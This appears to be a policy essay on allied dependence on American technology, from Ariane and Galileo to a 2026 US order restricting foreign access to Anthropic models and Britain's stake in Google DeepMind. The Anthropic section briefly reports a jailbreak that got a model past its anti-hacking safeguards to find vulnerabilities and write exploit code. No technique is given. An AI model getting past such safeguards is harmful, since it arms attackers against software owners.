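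Symphonie brought Europe some modest benefits even before it was launched. The share of Intelsat's contracts going to companies outside the United States rose from nothing on the first generation of satellites to 3 percent on the second, 6 percent on the third and at least 28 percent on the fourth. The CIA took this as evidence that the Europeans had won some of the work they wanted by building up their own expertise. Pressure from other members probably contributed too. Intelsat's members also accepted the principle of regional satellite systems, as long as these did not cause the global network significant economic harm.

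But the satellites still needed a rocket. Europe was developing one called Europa, with a British first stage, a French second stage and a German third stage. It never put a satellite into orbit. In 1968 the Symphonie partners asked NASA about a launch. NASA replied that it would launch the satellites for a fee if both sides could agree that the satellites were experimental. The partners understood this to mean that NASA would refuse to launch a commercial successor.

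American assurances then changed while Europe was deciding what to do. In October 1970 the State Department sent a letter that the Europeans read as a promise to launch their satellites unless two-thirds of Intelsat's members voted against a launch. Four months later, a second letter required two-thirds to vote in favor of one. Comsat and the American aerospace industry had lobbied for the stricter position. Meanwhile, NASA was inviting Europe to join the Space Shuttle program and contribute about $1 billion, roughly what a European rocket would cost. NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, hoped Europe would give up its own rocket and spend the money on cooperation, much as American officials had once hoped to talk Britain out of building bombs.

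France wanted a rocket regardless. It had put satellites into orbit with its own small launcher, Diamant, which succeeded on 10 of its 12 flights according to the French space agency, CNES (2014). French engineers were also building ballistic missiles, and ArianeGroup, which makes Ariane today, says this work contributed decisively to the new rocket. According to ESA's *Thirty-five years of Ariane*, France offered in December 1972 to pay the largest share of a launcher and carry the development risks. In return, it would be prime contractor and its partners would cover 40 percent of the cost.

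On July 31, 1973, ten countries agreed to a deal that included the rocket, though few of them cared about it as much as France did. The deal also included Spacelab, a laboratory that West Germany wanted to fly aboard the Shuttle, and a satellite that Britain wanted for communications at sea. Europa II had failed on its first flight in 1971, so the two Symphonie satellites went up on American rockets from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975. The contract with NASA allowed the partners to use them only for experimental and humanitarian purposes, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*.

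ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* traces the rocket's origin to the American demand for a non-compete clause. That is a little too simple, because France and West Germany reached their final agreement with NASA in June 1974, almost a year after the vote for Ariane, although the American position had been clear enough since 1968. André Lebeau, a former president of CNES, believed the vote could never have been won if the United States had sold the two launches without special conditions. In Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*, Hubert Curien, who led both CNES and the European Space Agency, also said that Symphonie helped bring Ariane about. So the French would have argued for a rocket anyway, and the American conditions probably helped them persuade everyone else.

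Ariane first flew on December 24, 1979, less than six and a half years after the vote. European governments did not have enough satellites to keep it busy, so it needed customers from elsewhere. The executive who proposed a company to sell the launches, Arianespace, recalls in Via Satellite that winning an order from Intelsat in 1977 made the idea more credible. By March 1984 Arianespace had orders to launch 27 satellites for 14 customers, five of them outside Europe, according to The Press' *Shuttle ‘unfair’ to Europeans* (1984). It was also complaining that NASA charged at most $20 million to carry a large satellite on a Shuttle flight that cost $275 million. (A Shuttle could carry more than one satellite, so the subsidy was smaller than those figures suggest.)

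Ariane then benefited from the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Ronald Reagan took most commercial satellites off the Shuttle that year, and American companies had few conventional rockets ready to replace it. By the mid-1990s Ariane was launching most of the world's commercial satellites, but it was still not a self-supporting business. A later version, Ariane 5, cost roughly $8–9 billion to develop, according to AIAA, the American aerospace engineers' institute, and European governments had traditionally paid such development costs.

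### GPS and Galileo

The United States never refused Europe the use of GPS. The American military launched the first GPS satellite in 1978, completed the system in 1995, and let anyone use the civilian signal for free. Until May 2000 it deliberately made that signal less accurate than the military one. European governments worried that ships, aircraft and phone networks would come to depend on a service that a foreign military could degrade or jam in a crisis. They planned Galileo as a civilian-run alternative, with an encrypted signal for police, armed forces and other public bodies.

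Washington objected to Galileo, and in December 2001 the deputy defense secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defense ministers with his concerns. The Europeans were considering frequencies that overlapped with a new GPS military signal, so American forces might be unable to jam Galileo on a battlefield without also jamming their own signal. EU ministers approved Galileo's development anyway in March 2002.

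The US and the EU settled the dispute in June 2004. The EU changed its signal plans so that either side could jam the other's civilian signals locally without losing its own protected ones, and the two sides agreed to make their civilian signals compatible. The deal made Galileo acceptable to Washington. Galileo also benefited, because manufacturers could now easily build receivers that used both Galileo and GPS.

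The larger delays came from Europe. The EU wanted private companies to pay about two-thirds of the cost of deploying the satellites and recover the money from users. Two groups of companies competed for the contract, then merged their bids in 2005, which left the EU with no other bidder. It was also unclear who would pay for a signal when GPS was free. The plan collapsed in 2007, and the EU took over the whole cost.

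Galileo began offering services in December 2016, eight years later than planned and almost fifteen years after its approval. The initial constellation cost about €10 billion, roughly three times the early estimates. It works well, and since January 2023 it has offered a free service accurate to about 20 centimeters. But Europe's independence in satellite navigation also depended on having rockets to launch the satellites. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Europe lost the Russian rockets it had been using for Galileo, and Europe's new Ariane 6 rocket was late, so in 2024 SpaceX launched four of the satellites from Florida.

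Britain had helped build Galileo but lost guaranteed access to its encrypted signal through Brexit. In 2018 the British government started planning its own system, at a projected cost of £5 billion, and in September 2020 it dropped the plan. Britain could still use GPS, including the American military signal, and would have had to pay for a whole constellation alone. Countries excluded from an allied program do not always build a rival, at least when another ally offers nearly the same thing.

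### Satellites without American parts

The fourth restriction arose from American satellite companies' use of cheap Chinese rockets. Two of the launches failed in the mid-1990s, and US investigators later accused the manufacturers Hughes and Loral of helping Chinese engineers find out why, which might also have helped China improve its missiles. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's munitions list in 1999. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), written for weapons, then applied to television satellites and their parts, even when another country assembled the satellites.

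In 2002, the French manufacturer Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite that customers could launch on a Chinese rocket without US approval. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* also found that European aerospace companies were avoiding American components to escape the licensing rules. Fleeter, an American small-satellite builder, said in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) that foreign companies would never have developed their own star trackers and radios if the United States had been a more open supplier.

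American manufacturers clearly lost ground after 1999, but estimates of how much vary widely:

- From 83 to 50 percent of the market, in figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Via Satellite's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) reports them, along with a rise in Alcatel's share from around 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004.
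- From 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005, in a study that the Air Force and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2007) carried out.
- From 73 to 27 percent, according to AIA's *Satellite Export Control Rules must be updated*. AIA is the American aerospace industry's lobby, and it wanted looser rules.

*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) argues that people blamed the rules for too much of this. The telecommunications bust of the early 2000s bankrupted several American satellite operators. The years before 1999 are also a poor baseline, because the United States had treated satellites as munitions for most of the time since 1976. While the rules were still in force, American companies' market share was rising again by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, higher than before the change. This recovery appears to contradict the former export official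 William Reinsch, who said in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) that the lost market share was gone permanently.

The timing supports Hoffner on the ITAR-free satellites. The industry counts revenue in the year of launch, and the first such satellite went up in April 2005, so ITAR-free sales can explain hardly any of the American decline up to that point. The manufacturer, by then Thales Alenia Space, had dropped the product by 2013. US investigators found that the most profitable version, the Spacebus 4000, had contained controlled American parts all along, because several American suppliers had neglected to get licenses.

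Even if Hoffner is right, the rules may have hurt American companies. In a 2007 government survey, companies reported that licensing problems had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. That was about 1 percent of American space revenue but 17 percent of foreign sales. Companies that wanted looser rules had a reason to exaggerate, though even half that sum would be a real loss. The rules probably lost American companies some orders and gave European component makers an opening, while much of the fall in market share had other causes. Congress moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's rules from 2014, but kept the ban on sales to China.

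### Why Ariane and Galileo worked

| Case | How far behind it started | Assured customer | Need for American parts | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan Calcul | No French machine came close to the 6600 | French public bodies, though the CEA bought American | Yes, an early large model was an American design | Ten years, without becoming independent |
| Ariane | Nine years after the first American launch to geostationary orbit, with French rockets to build on | European governments, but with too few satellites | Little, since Europe built the engines and stages | Over six years to the first flight |
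| Galileo | Seven years after GPS was complete | The EU, which paid for everything | Little for the service itself, but American rockets in 2024 | Almost fifteen years to the first services |
| ITAR-free satellites | Hardly at all, since Alcatel already sold satellites worldwide | None | Yes, despite the label | Three years from first marketing to first launch |

Ariane and Galileo both started years behind and succeeded, so the size of the initial gap does not explain much. It helped them most that the technology they had to match changed slowly. A rocket that could lift a satellite of a given weight into a given orbit in 1973 would still be useful in 1980, and Ariane's designers deliberately avoided anything that needed a technical breakthrough. GPS improved slowly enough that Galileo could arrive eight years late and still be worth having. CII, by contrast, had to compete with IBM, which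 kept bringing out better machines.

Customers could also use Europe's rockets and navigation satellites without giving up American ones. A satellite operator could buy one launch from Arianespace and the next from an American company, and a phone can use GPS and Galileo at the same time. But a bank that moved from IBM to CII in 1970 might have had to rewrite its software, and no embargo was forcing it to move.

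Public money was necessary but not enough, since the Plan Calcul had it too. It mattered more that governments kept paying when private customers were scarce, and that someone was clearly in charge. Europa divided its stages among three countries and failed. France led Ariane, paid the most and took the risk, while its partners received other projects they wanted. CII had a clear sponsor but sold mostly in France, and it was already in trouble by the time it found European partners.

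A frontier AI developer in an allied country would meet some of these conditions. Governments could fund it and promise to buy from it. Many customers could try its models without giving up American ones, because switching a program from one language model to another is usually much easier than replacing a mainframe was in 1970. The developer could also hire people who had worked in American laboratories, as the Ariane program drew on French missile engineers.

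Ariane and Galileo were helped most by how slowly rockets and navigation satellites changed. The AI frontier moves much faster, so the developer would not have that advantage. It would probably also train its models on American-designed chips, which Washington could withhold along with the models. French and German engineers were able to replace the satellite subsystems they failed to buy in 1970, with some delay, but the best AI chips would be far harder to replace.

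Allied governments might succeed with a more modest target, such as a model good enough for hospitals and tax offices. The capability those users need would rise slowly or not at all, so the project would be more like Galileo. An American cutoff therefore seems more likely to produce a useful reserve than a rival at the frontier. Washington could weaken either effort by restoring access, as it did in 1966 when it let the CEA's civilian side buy the 6600. After a cutoff, though, allied governments might want more than a letter from the State Department before they stopped paying for their own models.

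## The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it shut both models down for everyone. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later. Washington had long licensed the sale of computers and satellite parts to allies. But according to law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), it had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

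### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale, with filters meant to stop it from helping with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected partners use its strongest model to find and fix flaws in their own software. An earlier version, Mythos Preview, had gone to 200 institutions in 15 countries, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

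Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the problem with US officials on June 12, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A person close to Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply.

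The letter required Anthropic to apply for a license before exporting either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person" (News Times, 2026, citing Bloomberg). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Formally, this was a licensing requirement, not a ban, but it applied immediately and Anthropic had no license. The company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, as Anthropic told customers that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

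The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic obviously wanted to reach that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. People close to the matter also told the Financial Times that, days before Fable 5's release, agencies within the Commerce Department itself had tested and approved the model.

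On June 26, after two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that there were more than 100, all American companies and agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
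|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | More than 100 US organizations, including their foreign staff |
| July 1 | The public, worldwide | US organizations, with foreign partners still waiting |

The order was lifted with conditions. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for future releases. His department could require a license again "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to the Reuters story *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, published by techpartner.news. Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most capable models for testing before release.

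The restriction lasted longer than 18 days for some foreigners. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the order ended the offer within days. On July 1 the European Commission was still asking for the model and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, as Axios reported in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

### Is using a hosted model an export?

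An export control is a legal requirement to hold a government license before sending listed technology to foreigners. If a company in California releases controlled technology to a foreign national in its own office, American law treats that as an export to the person's home country, called a deemed export. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign under this rule. A French engineer with a green card could therefore have kept working with Mythos 5, while a French colleague on a temporary visa could not.

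The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs these controls, normally publishes lists of what needs a license. But it can also privately notify one company that a particular item now needs one, by sending it an "is informed" letter. These letters take effect immediately, without public comment, and the bureau had earlier used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that these letters don't need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. He testified that the Anthropic letter had not gone through that review (S&P Global, 2026). The State Department therefore had no formal say in an order that affected every American ally. In the 1960s, by contrast, the secretary of state weighed whether France should be allowed to buy two computers.

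Lutnick's letter cited both a rule against supplying the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, and a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power to impose interim controls before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the government some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for requiring a license for every foreigner in the world on that basis.

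The worldwide scope had some logic. Anyone with an account can use a hosted model, so a Chinese intelligence officer could work through a company in London as easily as one in Shanghai. Exempting Britain would have left that route open unless someone also checked who the British users were. But an officer could also work through an American company, and Lutnick later found a way to approve more than 100 of those.

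The larger legal problem is whether Anthropic exported anything at all. When a user in London sends a prompt to Fable 5, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only an answer goes abroad. Rozenshtein considers three things that the government might be controlling:

- The weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.
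- The answers might sometimes count. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack could arguably meet that definition. Most of what people ask a model for would not.
- Access to the running model is the hardest to fit into the law, and it is what the letter restricted.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that using software remotely is not an export if the customer never receives the code or the technology behind it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

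Commerce's best reply may be that access allows distillation, in which someone trains one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Access would then amount to a slow release of the technology. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument by comparison with ordinary software. With a lot of work, engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version as a deemed export. The comparison is a good one, though a judge who had read about Chinese laboratories distilling American models might think that distillation was the greater danger.

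Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so that case may never settle the question.

Allies should probably not put much hope in the courts anyway. If judges ruled that remote use is not an export, Congress could change the law. A government-owned program would not need export controls, since the owner of a service can decline to sell it. A ruling against Commerce would help allies most if the developers stayed private and the government directed them by license and order.

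The government also got a second company to limit access to its models without issuing an order. On June 26 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request and called the limit a short-term step. Kessler later told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate before a release. The letter to Anthropic may well have made the request to OpenAI more persuasive.

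### What allied governments did

Britain had a better claim to an exemption than most countries because its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had examined both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release. Keir Starmer's government reportedly spent the following weekend asking the White House to exempt British people and companies. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of that, as Koopman relayed in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (2026), and officials indicated they were more likely to lift the restriction for everyone than for particular allies. Another official called an exemption for any country "completely illogical", in a New York Post story that Awesome Capital reposted as *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026).

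These accounts of the lobbying and the refusal rest on unnamed sources, and the British government said much less in public. On June 16 a minister told the House of Lords that Britain was "in touch with the US Government" and watching the situation closely. One member asked whether ministers had sought an assurance that the controls would end once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. The minister replied that it was not for her to talk about American export decisions, according to the Hansard record of the debate, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Britain received no exemption, and British users regained access to Fable 5 on the same day as everyone else.

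The European Commission objected publicly. On June 14 its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that it was studying the practical consequences and that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, called for cooperation on frontier AI and said Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). She also called the cutoff another wake-up call for Europe.

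But while the controls were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other materials for AI. The EU was also preparing a regular technology dialogue with Washington that would cover frontier models and chips. Neither step suggests that Brussels wanted a break with Washington. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI developer Cohere, described a form of hedging to Axios, saying that governments were deciding to work with American companies where they could and "build around what we can't".

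On June 15, the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, published *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note that called for more European autonomy and treated the order as a step toward making such cutoffs normal. According to Shamir in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), French politicians who agree on little else, including the centrist Gabriel Attal and the far-right leader Jordan Bardella, also called for AI that Europe controls, as did Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. The agreement was broad, but these politicians did not have to give anything up to make that call.

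Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned against relying on a single provider for critical infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. That week, Canada also supported a proposal for a US-led AI coalition, and both positions are consistent with hedging.

South Korea had a different problem, because American officials were concerned that Mythos had reached partners too closely linked to China. Semafor says they reportedly had a South Korean telecommunications company in mind. If so, being based in an allied country did not protect the company. Seoul might have to give assurances about its firms' business with China before they could get access, and those are harder to give than a promise of loyalty in a war.

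The Decoder found that European experts disagreed about the remedy. Some called for huge joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. But a contract with Anthropic would have been little use in June, because the company had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers. An agreement with the US government would be stronger, especially if the US would lose trade benefits by breaking it.

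### "Trusted partners"

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Évian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner on June 15, representatives of several countries raised the idea, mainly with Lutnick, of giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The White House replied only that it had an open line of communication with its allies.

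It would matter a great deal whether Washington approved whole countries or individual companies. If Japan were a trusted partner, its government could presumably decide which Japanese hospitals and power companies needed the model most, but it might have no say if Washington approved companies one at a time. A scheme limited to the G7 would leave out South Korea.

At a lunch on June 17, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, proposed a US-led coalition to set rules for AI. Canada supported the proposal, but the leaders agreed to nothing binding, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026).

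Nine days later, Lutnick sent a letter restoring Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which were American organizations. The letter also covered their foreign employees, so a French engineer at an approved company in New York could use the model, but the people defending the French government's networks could not. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

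An ally on a list like that would have access but no right to vote on who else joined, object to its own removal, or receive notice. This would be better than no access, since a few months with Mythos 5 could help a power company fix a lot of dangerous software. But it falls well short of partnership, and Britain's experience under the Quebec Agreement suggests that even a signed promise from a president may not be enough.

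### Exclusion, or a security dispute?

The order can look like a trial run for shutting allies out. It restricted people because they were foreign, regardless of their country or purpose. British users lost access even though British officials had helped test the models. When Washington began restoring access to Mythos 5, it started with Americans, and it kept the power to impose the same restrictions again.

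But much of the evidence points to a security dispute that officials handled with the wrong tool. They said they were concerned about a jailbreak, and an official told the Financial Times that fixing it could end the standoff. An executive order of June 2 had set up voluntary testing before release but gave the government no way to stop a model. Export law gave it a way that could work within hours. One member of the House of Lords defended the Americans, saying that they had used the law available to them and that American companies had lost the models too.

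The choice of models also fits a security dispute better than an attempt to keep foreigners away from frontier AI, because GPT-5.5 stayed on sale abroad. Helen Toner, who directs a Georgetown University research center on security and technology, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because it stopped foreign governments from using the models for cyber defense just when they needed them.

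Anthropic's bad relations with the administration complicate both explanations. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked the June order to that dispute, but the administration said the two were unrelated. If the order was partly retaliation, allied users lost access partly because of a dispute that didn't involve them, which is unlikely to reassure them.

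A security dispute probably explains why the order began, but it doesn't fully explain how it ended. The government wrote a broad rule in a hurry on June 12. By June 26 it had had two weeks to think, and allied leaders had asked Lutnick in person for access, but he still approved only American organizations. Most governments would protect their own power grids first, though, and Mythos 5 is an unusually capable hacking tool. Anthropic itself had at first limited Glasswing to American participants, which had already annoyed foreign diplomats. So the June 26 list is some evidence that allies come second when access is scarce, but much weaker evidence that Washington wants to deny them access entirely.

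### How a permanent program would differ

The worldwide shutdown also hurt American customers, which probably helped the allies because American companies and security experts had their own reasons to demand the models back. A consolidated program could check who its users were from the start and then cut off foreigners without inconveniencing anyone at home. Lutnick's June 26 list was already a crude version of such a system. Even in June, the shutdown may have had little effect on the US government, since officials and company executives told the Financial Times that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models.

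Anthropic also wanted its foreign customers back, so it flew a technical team to Washington and trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time. A merged public-private company might lobby for foreign sales too, but a state-owned program would have much less reason to. The 18-day cutoff is therefore a poor guide to how long a cutoff by a single program would last.

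In other ways the episode was too mild to be good evidence about permanent exclusion. The Next Web reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and lost it without warning. This surely disrupted some of them, but the model had been on sale for three days, too short a time for many organizations to come to depend on it. They could also go back to Claude Opus 4.8 or switch to GPT-5.5. Organizations using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems lost more, because no model then on general sale was as good at finding them.

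A consolidated program would control Opus and GPT as well, so an excluded ally would need to look for models outside the United States. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 was free to download throughout the ban. Lionel Tarassenko, an adviser to Britain's national AI institute, told the Lords that the country should not rely on Chinese models either and should train its own. Ministers would find his argument harder to resist if the alternative to a British model were a Chinese one rather than a slightly older Claude.

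The reactions in June can't settle whether exclusion would create rivals at the frontier, because eighteen days was too short to build anything and many of the governments that complained were already paying for domestic AI. According to Cameron Kerry's *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), 46 countries had put public money into about 135 such projects by 2026. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary in 2013, compares the order to Edward Snowden's leaks that year, which exposed American surveillance of internet traffic. Barack Obama reassured Americans that one of the programs did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Angela Merkel called for a European internet, and Europe's highest court later struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

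Kerry expects the Anthropic order to damage trust much as the Snowden disclosures did, and that seems right. But 13 years after those disclosures, Europe still depended heavily on American technology. Distrust had led to new laws, long court cases, and some public funding for alternatives, but most customers kept buying American products because they were still available.

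## Britain and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models and has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company in California. In June 2026 British users lost access to two models because an American company had to stop serving them. Under a consolidated program, Britain could also lose Google DeepMind. The US government would not need to buy the laboratory or ask British ministers for permission, because an American company already owns it.

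### Who controls the laboratory

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up known for programs that learned by trial and error, in January 2014 for about £400 million. DeepMind gave its need for computing power as a reason for selling. Few politicians noticed the sale. According to Davies's history of British AI policy, *A Lost Decade?*, the government made no formal statement. The only mention of DeepMind in Parliament that year came months later, in a House of Lords debate on research spending.

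British ministers probably couldn't have stopped Google from buying DeepMind, which had almost no sales. Merger law let them intervene on national security grounds, but in most cases only if the target had a turnover above £70 million or the merger created a company with at least a quarter of some British market.

Google kept DeepMind separate from Google Brain, its AI laboratory in Mountain View, California, until April 2023. It then merged the two as Google DeepMind and made DeepMind cofounder Demis Hassabis chief executive. For the next three years, Hassabis ran most of Google's AI research from London.

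Alphabet owns DeepMind outright and could end that arrangement at any time. DeepMind's British company has earned its income mainly by doing research for other Alphabet companies, which may therefore legally own much of what its staff invent. Google trains Gemini on chips it designs, in its own data centers, most of which are in the United States. It has not published where it keeps Gemini's weights. Some copies may well be in Europe, but even a copy in Britain would belong to an American company.

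The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) names the other party as Google LLC, a US company in Mountain View, California. It gives the AI Security Institute priority technical access to Google's frontier models and British scientists priority access to its research tools. The memorandum runs for 36 months, but it is voluntary, has no legal force and commits neither party to spend money. Liz Kendall signed it as technology secretary and Hassabis as chief executive, but both posts had ceased to exist within eight months.

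### The move to California

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nobody took over as chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its technology chief, now runs the laboratory as a senior vice president and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026) lists Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app among Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities.

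Kavukcuoglu works in Mountain View. His move from London had been planned for more than a year. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported the plan in June 2025. Constantin's *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (2026) describes how oversight of Gemini moved with him. Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important part of Google's AI coding work, also moved from Britain to California.

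Google had business reasons for this. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that having researchers on two continents had complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places. Google's best model was also months late. (It has since released Gemini 4.)

*London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), a Bloomberg column that ThePrint republished, treats the reshuffle as a loss for London. It argues that governments should care where a company's top executives work, because the big decisions and many of the best jobs tend to follow them. The column does not blame Alphabet, which had paid for the right to run DeepMind as it pleased.

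Google disputes that power has left London. Three DeepMind engineers said power was moving to Mountain View, but a Google spokesperson replied that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in Britain (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). In November Google announced on its blog that it planned to buy another building in King's Cross, which suggests that it doesn't intend to leave the city (Alessi, 2026, *We’re expanding our London home in King's Cross*).

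Google can keep many researchers in London while executives in California decide what they work on. This weakens Britain's bargaining position, because an American program would need less help from London to continue work on Gemini. In 1942 Sir John Anderson called British atomic research "a dwindling asset", and the description fits Google DeepMind fairly well.

### If Washington ordered Gemini into the program

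If Washington ordered Alphabet to put Gemini's development under the consolidated program, Alphabet might sue, but it would have to comply in the meantime unless an American judge suspended the order.

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June covered the company's own foreign employees. Similar wording would lock most of DeepMind's London staff out of Gemini, and many would probably find out when their logins stopped working. Being outside the US would restrict them further. A green card would protect a British engineer in Mountain View, but sending controlled code to DeepMind's office in King's Cross is an ordinary export, which would generally need a license whoever received it.

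The US government would have good reason to make exceptions, since it would want the researchers' help and would not want them working for anyone else. The Commerce Department made an exception in late June for foreign staff at approved American organizations. The program could license named researchers in London or ask them to move to California. A classified program would be stricter because US security clearances normally go only to citizens, though the Manhattan Project found a way to admit the British scientists it wanted.

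Google could move everyone else to work outside Gemini, such as biology or weather forecasting, or lay them off. British law requires an employer to consult staff for at least 45 days before making 100 or more of them redundant, so ministers would have a few weeks to respond.

A single US program would also affect London offices other than DeepMind's. Shehadi reported in April 2026, in *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London*, that Anthropic was planning offices there for 800 employees and that OpenAI would double its London staff of 200. A program that included all three companies could lock out their British researchers in the same week.

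### What British investment law could do

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine a deal that might threaten national security, freeze it while they decide, and then attach conditions, block it, or unwind it if it has already gone through. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to 5 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Act doesn't cover Google's purchase of DeepMind because it applies only to deals from November 2020 onward. The 2023 merger with Google Brain fell within that period, but ministers have only six months to act once they know about a deal, and Google announced the merger publicly.

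The Act applies when someone acquires control of a company or an asset, so whether it covered the American program would depend largely on the program's form.

If the US government directed Alphabet by order without changing who owned its shares, nobody would have bought anything. Ministers could still argue that the order gave the US government a right over DeepMind's British company, since under the Act even material influence over a company's policy can count as control. That argument seems weak, because every regulator influences the companies it regulates, and a British court would probably hesitate to treat a foreign law as an acquisition.

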